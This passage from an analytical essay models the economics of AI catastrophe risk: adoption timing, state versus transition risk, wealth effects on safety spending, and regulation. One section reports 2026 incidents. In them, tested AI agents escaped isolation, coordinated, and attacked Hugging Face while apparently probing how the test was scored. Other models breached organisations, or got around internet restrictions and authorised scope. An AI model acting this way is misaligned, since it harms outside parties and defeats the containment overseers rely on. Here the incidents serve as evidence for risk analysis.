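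In a variation on the example, there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous. If it is safe, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of the two periods, worth 1.9 in total. If it is dangerous, adoption leads either to a warning, with a net loss of 2, after which society stops, or straight to a catastrophe with a loss of 100. Adoption is then better than abstaining only if the warning comes first in at least 85% of the dangerous cases. This threshold is very sensitive to the other numbers. It falls to about 10% if the benefits of safe AI last forever, but rises to 91% if the loss from catastrophe is also raised to 1,000. Nobody has data from which to estimate the share of extinction risks that give a warning.

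If harm takes time to appear, its absence so far is weaker evidence of safety. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (2026), Liski and Salanié study experiments that push some quantity to untried levels and may trigger a catastrophe that occurs only after a random delay. Past experiments may therefore have already triggered a catastrophe that has yet to occur. They find that it can be optimal to stop experimenting and resume later, which gives the consequences of earlier steps time to appear. In Gans's reversible example, if only half of harmful AI were discovered by the end of the first period, even with full adoption, the cut-off would fall from 49% to just under 40%, and the planner with a belief of 40% would no longer adopt.

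By the time use reveals a harm or raises concern about one, wide adoption may have made it larger or harder to undo. In his commentary, Gans mentions leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon, which governments eventually banned, but only after lead had poisoned people and chlorofluorocarbons had depleted the ozone layer. He also cites the concern that social media damages children's mental health, which regulators have no simple way to address because the platforms are so widespread.

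### The test failures of 2026

Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. Less than six weeks later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They mainly seemed to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

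Anthropic similarly disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

Testing revealed these failures, rather than customers' use. That counts against the view that only adoption can reveal harm, at least for harm from agents exceeding their instructions. Tests have also stopped a release. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

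But delay is the only downside of lab learning in Gans's model, whereas here outside organisations were attacked. Harm of this kind should be subtracted from the value of testing. In the earlier example with μ at 40% and a test that catches 80% of harmful AI, waiting for the test is worth 0.396 and full reversible adoption is worth 0.34. Testing would lose its advantage if it caused expected harm of more than 0.056, or about 6% of one period's benefit from full adoption. If a system could cause a catastrophe during testing, there would be some risk even with no users.

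The Hugging Face attack also makes it harder to separate laboratory testing from use. It involved hundreds of agents working together, behaviour that a test of a single agent could not have revealed. Tests at a realistic scale reveal more, but they can also do more damage if containment fails.

The attack was a survivable warning, and it resembled the loss of control that many researchers fear. It is less clear how much time such a warning leaves. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had made the breach public. A week's delay is tolerable after a limited intrusion, but it could be fatal if a system can do irreversible harm within days.

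Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Halting evaluations limits the harm from testing but also cuts off a source of information. Gans attributes the same drawback to a pause in adoption.

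The warning did not prevent another failure. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during a training run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Gans's planner removes the danger by no longer using harmful AI, but OpenAI continued to train and test its models after July, and its containment was still unreliable two months later.

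## Whether risk comes from time spent or from each new step

How much a pause in training new models would help after failures like these depends on where the danger comes from. State risk accrues for as long as society remains at a given level of technology. If existing models are dangerous in every month they run, for example, a pause leaves that danger in place. Transition risk comes from developing or introducing a technology, such as building a new model and running it for the first time. A pause removes this risk while the pause lasts.

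Nuclear arsenals mostly pose state risk, because the same weapons could start a war in any year. An experiment with a new virus mostly poses transition risk, because the danger comes from running the experiment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out how speed affects both kinds of risk, starting with a society that does not change its safety policy. The formulas below come from the 2024 version of their paper.

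### Counting risk by technology level

In the state-risk model, the hazard h(A) depends only on the level of technology, A. It is the net effect of the dangers and protections that each level brings. It may rise or fall as technology advances, but it is always above zero. Technology advances without limit along a fixed path.

Cumulative risk is the hazard added up over time:

R = ∫ h(A(t)) dt

Let v(A) be the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches level A. Crossing a small stretch of technology, dA, then takes a time of dA/v(A). Putting this in place of dt gives (equation 2 in the paper)

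R = ∫ h(A) / v(A) dA

The sum now runs over technology levels, starting from today's. Society passes through every level once, and each level carries the same risk per year at any speed. Speed changes only the time spent at each level, so doubling the speed over any range of levels halves the risk from that range.

In the earlier case of 50 years at 0.5% risk a year, crossing the same levels in 25 years lowers R from 0.25 to 0.125 and the chance of catastrophe from 22.1% to 11.8%.

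Acceleration can still make the near future more dangerous. Suppose five levels lie ahead, with hazards of 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.9%, 0.3% and 0.1% a year, after which the danger is over. A society that spends ten years at each level has a 15.6% chance of catastrophe in total, and one that spends five years at each has an 8.1% chance. After 15 years, however, the faster society has already been through the most dangerous level, and its chance of having suffered a catastrophe is 6.3%, compared with 2.5% for the slower one. The slower society's cumulative risk stays lower until year 25, when it also reaches 8.1%. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner raise the possibility that growth looks risky only for this reason, but they accept that concern for the short term can justify slowing down.

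A temporary burst of speed also helps, because everything after it arrives earlier. In the simulation, all technology immediately advances by ten years' worth of progress, a 22% increase in its level. This lowers R by about 0.011 and raises the chance of survival, which is about 65%, by 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the simulation sets today's hazard at 0.1% a year.

### Why the total must be finite

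This argument works only if R is finite. If R is infinite, a temporary acceleration subtracts only a finite amount from it, so catastrophe remains certain. A permanent acceleration can make R finite, which makes survival possible. Suppose the hazard is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology grows in proportion to elapsed time, the hazard falls like 1/t, which is too slow to make R finite. If technology grows with the square of elapsed time, the hazard falls like 1/t², and R is finite.

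The model so far gives no reason to expect advanced technology to be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that, if technology has raised the hazard up to now, following this part of their argument means accelerating in the "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. They also cite the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted, rather than defended, the idea of a temporary "time of perils". They defend it by arguing that richer societies will pay more for safety, an argument that requires a model of policy.

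### What stopping does

Permanent stagnation keeps technology, and therefore the hazard, at one level, so catastrophe is eventually certain. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50% after 693 years and 95% after about 3,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but society would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biological dangers of the past century again. If such shocks kept recurring, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

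This theorem is about permanent stagnation, but 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the December 2025 version for business readers, uses it to argue against waiting in general. A temporary pause adds only a finite amount of state risk, which depends on the level at which society pauses. Five years at 0.1% a year add 0.005 to R, or about half a percentage point. Five years at 1% a month add 0.6, enough for a 45% chance of catastrophe. The theorem doesn't show which of these cases a government faces.

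A commenter in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* objects that stagnation might be better if today's risk is low and the peak ahead is high. This is true over a limited period. Suppose today's hazard is 0.1% a year, and crossing the dangerous levels would add 0.25 to R before the danger ended. A society that stopped today would add less than 0.25 to R over the first 250 years, but more after that. Stopping would then be safer for the next few generations but worse for civilisation's long-run survival.

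The claim that stagnation makes catastrophe certain also requires certainty that current technology is dangerous. In a passage that 2PM quotes, the December 2025 version says that stagnation is safe only if current technology poses no existential risk. If there is a 20% chance that it poses none, permanent stagnation gives a 20% chance of surviving human-made dangers, and advancing technology is safer only if it gives a better chance. Natural catastrophes hardly affect the comparison, since an estimate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite puts their hazard below one in 870,000 a year.

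### A jump that does not last

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a temporary jump in the level of technology, after which society returns to its original path. The jump can raise or lower R. The effect per year is the hazard at the new level minus the hazard at the old one.

In the example with five levels, suppose society reaches the third level five years early but still leaves it on the original date. It spends five years at a hazard of 0.9% instead of 0.3%, which adds 0.03 to R. If it instead reaches the fourth level five years early and leaves that level on schedule, it spends five years at 0.3% instead of 0.9%, and R falls by 0.03. Acceleration always helps in this model because it saves time, whereas a temporary jump only exchanges time at one level for time at another. A company causes such a jump if it releases a dangerous model a year early without bringing forward the work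 that would make it safe.

A pause followed by catching up lowers the risk instead. If society stays five extra years at the second level and then crosses the third in five years instead of ten, the chance of catastrophe falls from 15.6% to 13.1%. Crossing the third level in five years without the pause would lower it further, to 11.8%, so the pause is useful only if it makes the faster crossing possible.

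The theorem that slowing down raises state risk applies to time that society never makes up, and with AI, society might make up the lost time. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, even while a laboratory waits. A laboratory that starts a year late can therefore match the original pace of research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it still used half, its research would start out twice as fast.

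### Risk from each new step

For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of progress. With policy held fixed, their formula amounts to

h = c(A) × v^z

where c(A) measures how dangerous it is to develop the technology at level A, and z measures how strongly the hazard responds to speed (the paper uses the Greek letter zeta). Dividing by v, as before, gives the risk over all levels:

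R = ∫ c(A) × v^(z − 1) dA

Going v times faster multiplies the hazard in each year by v^z but divides the number of years by v, so cumulative risk is multiplied by v^(z − 1). If z is 1, the two effects cancel and speed does not change cumulative risk. If z is 2, doubling the speed doubles it.

Suppose progress requires ten steps, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe at the original speed. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.99 to the tenth power, so the total risk is 9.6%. The table shows how the chance of catastrophe changes with speed.

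| z | Half speed | Original speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | 18.2% | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 13.2% | 9.6% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 1.5 | 6.9% | 9.6% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |

The value of z depends on whether new technologies are more dangerous together than one after another. In the economist Chad Jones's model of technological progress as Russian roulette, and in a later model about AI, each development carries its own risk regardless of what else is happening, so z is 1. A higher value seems plausible if the people who check new models have less time for each one when many arrive at once. A lower value would fit if one period of heightened alert covers several experiments. Nobody has estimated z for AI, so anyone whose argument relies on transition risk needs to justify their choice of z.

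With transition risk alone, a permanent halt is safer than continuing at any speed because it prevents all further risk. If society stops for good after four of the ten steps, its total risk is 3.9%. But slowing down can increase risk, because a slow society still takes all ten steps. At z = 0.5, moving at quarter speed raises the chance of catastrophe from 9.6% to 18.2%. At z = 1, a delay reduces risk only if people use the time to make the remaining steps less dangerous.

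The December 2025 version considers state risk and transition risk together. According to the passage that 2PM quotes, faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation (z above 1). The speed that minimises combined risk may then be finite, but it is above zero if there is any state risk. The quoted passage does not support 2PM's conclusion that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". Whether z is above 1 is an open empirical question.

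### Safety that keeps to the calendar

Even with pure state risk, acceleration can be disastrous if safety does not speed up along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show this with a hazard that has two parts:

h = A × x, where x = (1 + t)^(−2)

Here x stands for policies and tools that make society safer over time, whatever the level of technology, and more advanced technology is always more dangerous. If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, the hazard is (1 + t)^(k − 2), and its sum over all future time, R, is finite only if k is below 1. An acceleration that raises k from below 1 to above 1 therefore makes R infinite and reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero.

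If the hazard is scaled to start at 1% a year, then with k = 0.5, R is 0.02 and the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 2%. On the faster path, with k = 1.5, the chance is 16.5% within 99 years and 86% within 9,999 years. The hazard also falls on this path, reaching 0.1% a year after 99 years, but so slowly that the chance of a catastrophe keeps rising towards certainty.

This does not contradict the earlier theorem, because the earlier model assumed that everything that determines the hazard changes along with technology. Here, a society that reaches a given level of technology sooner has had less time to prepare for it, so that level is more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore limit their result to "a perfectly balanced acceleration".

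### From all technology to AI alone

Soon after the 2024 version appeared, James Pethokoukis applied it to AI in *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please! He argued that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to danger. He concluded that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk.

This requires that AI mainly poses state risk. At a constant hazard of 0.5% a year, completing ten steps in five years instead of 20 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 9.5% to 2.5%. If each step instead carries a 1% risk at any speed, the chance is 9.6% on either schedule. If z is 2, going four times as fast raises it from 9.6% to 33.1%. The article also assumes that AI is safe once the steps are complete. If the hazard stayed at 0.5% a year afterwards, catastrophe would eventually be certain on both schedules.

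His argument also requires protection against AI to arrive sooner by a large enough margin. Suppose a dangerous AI capability arrives in year 20 and creates a hazard of 1% a year until a defence arrives in year 30. The defence might be a way to control such systems, or software that resists their attacks. The effect of doubling the speed depends on what speeds up.

| What goes twice as fast | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of catastrophe |
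|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 20 | Year 30 | 9.5% |
| Everything | Year 10 | Year 15 | 4.9% |
| The dangerous capability only | Year 10 | Year 30 | 18.1% |
| The defence only | Year 20 | Year 15 | 0% |

Acceleration lowers the risk here only if it brings the defence forward by more years than the danger. For example, if the dangerous capability arrives ten years early, a defence originally due in year 30 must arrive before year 20 for the risk to fall.

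Faster AI development could achieve this, because AI can speed up many kinds of research, including safety research. Gan reports Dario Amodei's argument that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could a few years ago, but notes that nobody has measured how much their work reduces the hazard. Other protections depend less on research. Legislatures need time to pass laws, and companies need time to replace vulnerable software. Pethokoukis himself gives the example of early nuclear weapons, which he considers more dangerous than today's because they had fewer safety protocols and controls. Some of those protocols presumably came from experience and negotiation, which faster weapons research would not have sped up as much.

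Speeding up the defence alone is the safest option in the table. Gan (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, noting that Trammell and Aschenbrenner study the speed of technology but not its direction. Moving computing power from making models stronger to making them safer changes the direction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that choices about direction may matter more. For example, they suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research.

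The current version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper also claims less than the one Pethokoukis used. In 2024, they called the trade-off between technological development and long-term survival "typically illusory". In the abstract of the December 2025 version, they say only that there is no trade-off between consumption and cumulative risk while growth is below the rate that minimises risk. Anyone who wants to speed up AI on this basis must therefore show that growth is still below that rate, which the theory alone cannot establish.

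### A model with both kinds of AI risk

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies both kinds of risk to AI alone. As in the AI Futures Project's example, 18 months at full speed carry a 75% chance of catastrophe (R of about 1.39), and state and transition risk each contribute half of R. The transition hazard is proportional to speed, so z is 1. If each level stayed as dangerous as before, halving the speed would double the state risk and leave the transition risk unchanged, raising the chance of catastrophe to 87.5%. This is consistent with the balanced-acceleration argument.

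But each level becomes less dangerous over time in this model, because safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. If a one-year pause at the start provided that research, R for the later climb would fall to about 0.50 and the chance of catastrophe to 39%, not counting the danger during the pause from models already running. The pause would reduce total risk unless those models averaged a hazard above 7.4% a month. In the calibration, the hazard at full speed averages about 2.3% a month over the first 15 months, including transition risk, so an early pause looks clearly worthwhile.

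The conclusion depends on how much the research reduces later hazards. If a year of research cut them by only a tenth, the pause would lower total risk only if the existing models' hazard stayed below about 1.2% a month. The calculation shows that delay can lower risk in a model of AI alone, even with the same division between state and transition risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use. It does not show that a real pause would work, because we don't know how productive the research would be.

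### Faster adoption at a fixed level of technology

Wider adoption of existing AI is a different kind of change from developing more advanced AI. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a commentary on an earlier version of the theory, points out that ideas in academic papers do no direct damage and that risk arises when people implement them. A civilisation might safely know how to make nuclear weapons if it never built any. If AI is similar, the risk depends on how widely people use it as well as on how advanced it is.

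Suppose a given level of AI would create a hazard of 0.5% a year if the whole economy used it, and proportionately less at lower adoption. With 30% adoption for 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is 7.2%. With 60% adoption over the same period, it is 13.9%, because the hazard doubles. Under the integral argument, nothing offsets this increase, because technology is not advancing any faster. Doubling adoption would lower the risk only if it ended the danger in less than 25 years, for instance because wider use revealed how to make AI safe or because customers' payments funded better protection.

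## How growth changes what society will pay for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect danger to subside eventually because richer societies will pay more for safety. As people consume more, each further unit of consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. They will therefore give up a larger share of their consumption to stay alive, which economists call a wealth effect. In "Securing Posterity," an essay for general readers in *Works in Progress*, Aschenbrenner points out that people sacrifice much more to prevent deaths today than they did a century ago.

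### The value of a year of life

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) measures the effect by how many years of consumption a year of life is worth. American estimates value the life of a 40-year-old at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that person might still live. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

How quickly this figure rises with income depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. With today's consumption set to 1, Jones uses the standard formula

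u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

which becomes ū + log c if γ is 1. Death has a utility of zero, and Jones sets the constant ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today. If consumption doubles, a year of life becomes worth 6.7 years of consumption if γ is 1, 13 if γ is 2, and 25.5 if γ is 3.

Utility also has an upper limit when γ is above 1. When γ is 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would raise it by no more than a sixth.

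### A planner who can buy safety

In the 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the level of technology A determines how much people could consume, and a planner chooses the share x that they do consume, so C = A × x. The planner gives up the rest for safety, by paying for things such as pandemic detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing. The hazard is

h = h0 × A^α × x^β

where h0 is a constant. Since α is above zero, better technology is always more dangerous if policy stays the same. Since β is above 1, each further sacrifice achieves less than the one before.

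The model also assumes that β is larger than α. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the same share, x, as before, the hazard doubles. If they keep their old level of consumption and put all the new capacity into safety, x halves and so does the hazard.

The planner gives up consumption until the last sacrifice costs as much as the risk it removes is worth. Rearranging the paper's condition for this gives

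h = C^(1 − γ) / (βV)

where V is the expected value of civilisation's future, after discounting. While society is poor, extra consumption is so valuable that the planner sacrifices nothing, and the hazard rises with technology. The formula applies once sacrifices begin. If γ is above 1, V approaches an upper limit while consumption keeps growing, so the hazard falls towards zero. If γ is below 1, V grows as fast as C^(1 − γ), and the hazard settles at a constant level.

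The table applies the paper's long-run formulas to the simulation's other parameters, which include 2% growth and a 2% discount rate.

| Curvature of utility (γ) | Hazard in the long run | Long-run survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year | Impossible |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Impossible |
| 1.5 | Falls by 0.4% a year | Possible |
| 2 | Falls by 0.7% a year | Possible |
| 3 | Falls by 1% a year | Possible |

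Survival is therefore possible only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate from macroeconomics. Such estimates come from ordinary economic behaviour, and the model extends them to incomes far higher than anyone has had.

### The existential risk Kuznets curve

The resulting path resembles the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to prioritise clean air. In the simulation, which starts in 1949, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks at about 0.17% around 2049. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the date of the peak partly to make the graph clear, so that date is not a forecast.

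Of the cumulative risk of about 0.43 from today onward, only about 0.03 comes before the peak. The rest builds up over the centuries of slow decline that follow. During this decline, the share of potential output that people consume eventually halves about every 58 years, but consumption still grows by 0.8% a year because technology grows by 2%.

The decline in risk depends on continued growth. With the simulation's parameters, survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of elapsed time. If growth slowed until technology advanced by the same amount each year, catastrophe would be certain, even though people would keep getting richer.

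Policy also changes the effect of a temporary jump in technology. Before the planner starts to sacrifice consumption, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard for as long as the jump lasts. After that point, the planner responds to the extra wealth with stricter policy, and the same jump lowers the hazard by about 13%.

### How expected growth lowers risk today

Expectations of faster growth raise V, the value of the future, so the planner will give up more consumption to protect it. The hazard therefore falls before anyone has become richer. In the simulation, a 10% increase in V lowers the hazard by about 7% if the planner is already sacrificing consumption. If not, the hazard doesn't change unless V rises enough for the planner to start.

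This effect is limited because utility has a ceiling. At the peak of the simulated curve, V is already about 73% of its highest possible value, so better growth prospects could lower the hazard at that moment by at most about 22%.

Greater concern for the future reduces the hazard more than growth in technology does. Halving the discount rate would eventually double V and cut the hazard by about 43%. Doubling the level of technology, which takes 35 years at 2% growth, cuts the hazard by 13%.

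### Policy when new steps are dangerous

A policy response can also make acceleration safer when the danger comes from introducing new technologies. With policy fixed, going faster raises this transition risk if z, the exponent on speed, is above 1. Once the planner is sacrificing consumption, a brief acceleration raises it only if

z > 1 + β/(γ − 1)

When β and γ are both 2, the threshold is 3. Suppose z is 1.5. If policy stayed fixed, doubling the speed of progress through some range of technology would raise the risk from that range by 41%. When the planner adjusts policy, the risk falls by 29%, because the higher hazard makes it worth giving up more consumption during the faster progress.

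The response is this powerful because one sacrifice protects against every experiment under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well however many laboratories are running experiments. Safety equipment, by contrast, has to be bought for each laboratory. Much AI safety work looks more like the equipment, because testing one new model uses experts and computing power that could have gone to testing another. The higher threshold is therefore a poor guide to AI unless protection can cover many models at once.

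### When a richer society should stop

Jones draws a more cautious lesson from the wealth effect. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries a constant hazard h while society uses it. If society stops, the danger ends and people keep what they have gained. The planner should continue as long as

h × v(c) < g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss from one more year and the right side is the gain. As people grow richer, v(c) rises until the gamble is no longer worth taking.

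Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year and tries annual existential risks of 1% and 2%, which he calls "completely made up". At a 1% risk, the planner stops using AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six.

| Curvature of utility (γ) | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
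| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the hazard is 2%, the planner never starts at any value of γ in the table. The extreme result in the first row therefore depends on both the form of the utility function and a hazard that nobody can measure to within a factor of two.

Even a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite, would not justify a large gamble if γ is 2 or more. With Jones's utility function, a planner would accept at most a 14.3% risk in a single gamble for infinite consumption if γ is 2, and 7.7% if γ is 3. People on low incomes should be more willing to gamble because extra consumption is worth more to them.

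Longer lives are an exception because they remain valuable even when extra consumption matters little. Suppose people die at a rate of 1% a year and discount the future by another 1%. A life with constant annual utility is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of utility. If AI halved mortality, that would rise to 1/0.015, or 66.7 years. A planner would accept up to a 25% chance of immediate extinction in exchange, even with no rise in consumption. Jones's fuller model gives about the same figure with γ at 3, and he finds that large risks can remain acceptable even if the planner discounts the future very little. A 25% risk would still cut humanity's probability of long-run survival by a quarter.

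These results are about when to stop rather than how fast to go. If AI doubled both the growth rate and the hazard, the planner would reach the same stopping level of consumption in half the time, with the same total risk. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online post that extends Jones's model, adds the option of a pause. An August 2025 correction to the post shows that a pause is optimal for some parameter values, contrary to the original table.

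As society gets richer, the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model buys safety and lets growth continue, while Jones's planner, who can't buy safety, escapes all danger by stopping growth. So greater wealth does not by itself favour faster growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a similar contrast between two older models in which inventors choose between ordinary and safety technology. In Jones's 2016 model, growth competes with safety for inventors but isn't bad in itself. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, faster growth can also lower total risk by making society turn to safety sooner.

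Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare scenarios that range from abundance to extinction caused by AI. They find that even a small probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety, and that in some cases the planner would prefer not to develop transformative AI, which they define as AI that eventually outperforms people at every economically valuable task. Such a refusal is easy to understand when utility is bounded, because the limited gain from AI may not outweigh the risk of losing everything to extinction.

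### How much to spend now

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

Jones's other starting point is the $10 million that policymakers spend to save a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over 20 years, Jones calculates that it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. Spending that removed only half of the risk would be worth half as much.

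In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on safety is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), which also reports that over 20% is justified in some scenarios. A column in DT Next gives the average across his simulations as 8%.

Klement, in *preventing the terminator scenario*, lists optimal safety spending under several assumptions. Halving the assumed risk gives 8.3% of GDP. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the optimum is 5.9%. Counting the lives of children and grandchildren raises it to 29.5%.

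The minimum of 1% of GDP is easier to defend than the larger figures. It costs each American about $900 a year, or $9,000 over a decade. If a life is valued at $10 million, the benefit matches that cost when the spending lowers the chance of extinction by 0.09 percentage points. That is a modest target if the risk is several per cent and safety research is productive, but nobody has shown how much the risk falls for each billion dollars spent.

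In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, today's hazard is 0.1% a year, or about 1% a decade, yet the planner spends nothing on safety until about 2049. This is mainly because early spending reduces the hazard so little. Giving up 1% of consumption lowers it by only about 2%, to 0.098% a year, whereas Jones considers spending that can halve the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that zero spending today is an unappealing feature of their formula. If the hazard responded more strongly to initial spending, the planner would start spending immediately, and the long-run results would not change. The simulation is therefore not good evidence that AI safety can wait.

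### Whether the danger is temporary

Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve provides the best argument that humanity is in a temporary "time of perils", but he finds it unconvincing. Harris's *Summary* (2023) of Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward* gives three reasons, all of which address Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the argument.

One objection is that the 2020 version makes consumption the source of risk, while the most worrying dangers, such as engineered pathogens, come from technology. In the 2024 version, the hazard rises directly with technology, and the curve still appears.

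Thorstad also doubts that more effort will always reduce risk. Protecting the Earth from asteroids, for example, would require deflection technology that could itself be dangerous in military hands. The later version assumes that β is larger than α, so it does not resolve this doubt. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if β is not larger than α, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to nothing, so speed can't change the chance of long-run survival. This argument defends acceleration only if it doesn't matter how soon the catastrophe comes.

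His remaining objection is that real policy may be far from optimal, which the later version acknowledges but does not resolve.

Some readers of Harris's summary replied that Thorstad had mentioned the main reason for expecting safety only in a footnote. They argued that an artificial general intelligence that reliably shared human goals could manage other dangers. Another reader doubted that it would reduce every risk almost to zero forever. The footnote's argument is about what technology can do, so it does not support the claim that wealth makes societies careful.

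Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, concluded that the 2020 version's more specific results should shift people's beliefs only slightly. They accepted that richer people would optimally spend more on protecting their future, but they expected other reasonable formulas for the hazard to overturn many of the remaining conclusions. They also noted that growth in the model depended on an ever-growing population.

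The 2024 version removes the dependence on population, and its appendix extends the results beyond one particular formula. However, the results still apply only when all technology speeds up together, so they do not settle the critics' point that survival may depend on which technologies arrive first.

### Governments that do not act as the planner does

A commenter on that critique objected that using a single global planner meant "assuming away approximately all of the problem", since such a planner would never have built nuclear arsenals. A reply agreed that the world spends too little on safety but blamed short-sightedness more than countries' indifference to one another. The model includes some short-sightedness, because its planner discounts the future, but no separate countries.

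Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) list the assumption of optimal policy among their main caveats, and cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that actual policy falls far short of optimal even at conventional discount rates. Jones's estimates suggest the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of greater wealth. They also stress that their results are no argument against regulation, because growth makes the world safer in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

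How severe a failure would have to be depends on its form. Suppose governments act as if civilisation's future were worth only a tenth of what the planner thinks it is worth. In a rough calculation with the simulation's parameters, the annual risk then peaks about 80 years later, at about 0.9% instead of 0.17%. The chances of long-run survival are then roughly as follows.

| Weight that governments give the future | Technology grows 2% a year | Technology grows 4% a year |
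|---|---|---|
| The planner's | 65% | 82% |
| One-tenth of the planner's | 10% | 33% |

Neglect on this scale does far more harm than slow growth, but faster growth still helps. Neglect would remove that benefit only if it worsened as society grew richer. With γ at 1.5, the hazard would stop falling if the weight that governments gave the future halved every time consumption quadrupled, and faster growth could not then make survival possible. Faster growth could also be harmful if safety policy improved only with time, regardless of wealth.

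In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner still attribute the Kuznets curve to "a planner's willingness to pay", so applying it to AI requires separate evidence that governments will respond as that planner would.

### Wealth during a rapid AI take-off

Even if a government responded perfectly, society might not get rich fast enough to reduce the hazard sufficiently. In Gan's scenario of 18 months of very rapid progress, the final model's hazard without protection is about 57 times the proposed monthly ceiling. If consumption grew by 10% a year, it would rise by about 15% over those 18 months. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, with V held constant, implies that this would lower the hazard by only 7% if γ is 1.5 and 13% if γ is 2. Cutting the hazard to the ceiling would require consumption to rise about 57-fold if γ is 2, and more than 3,000-fold if γ is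 1.5.

Gan instead treats safety as knowledge that comes from research, and that knowledge can grow much faster than household income. Governments could pay for the research out of the wealth they already have, as Jones recommends. Faster growth would add very little to what they could afford over such a short period.

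## What regulation changes

Besides paying for safety research, a government can regulate AI. Taxes and quotas change how fast AI spreads or advances. Rules that apply only to some sectors change which sectors adopt first. Required safeguards reduce the damage from each use, and testing rules change what the regulator finds out and when.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, rules about adoption cannot change the chance of a disaster, so a tax on adoption only reduces the damage if one happens. A limit on development can lower the probability of catastrophe if the steps it prevents are themselves dangerous. A test lowers that probability only if the test itself is safe and someone acts on the result.

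### A separate tax for each sector

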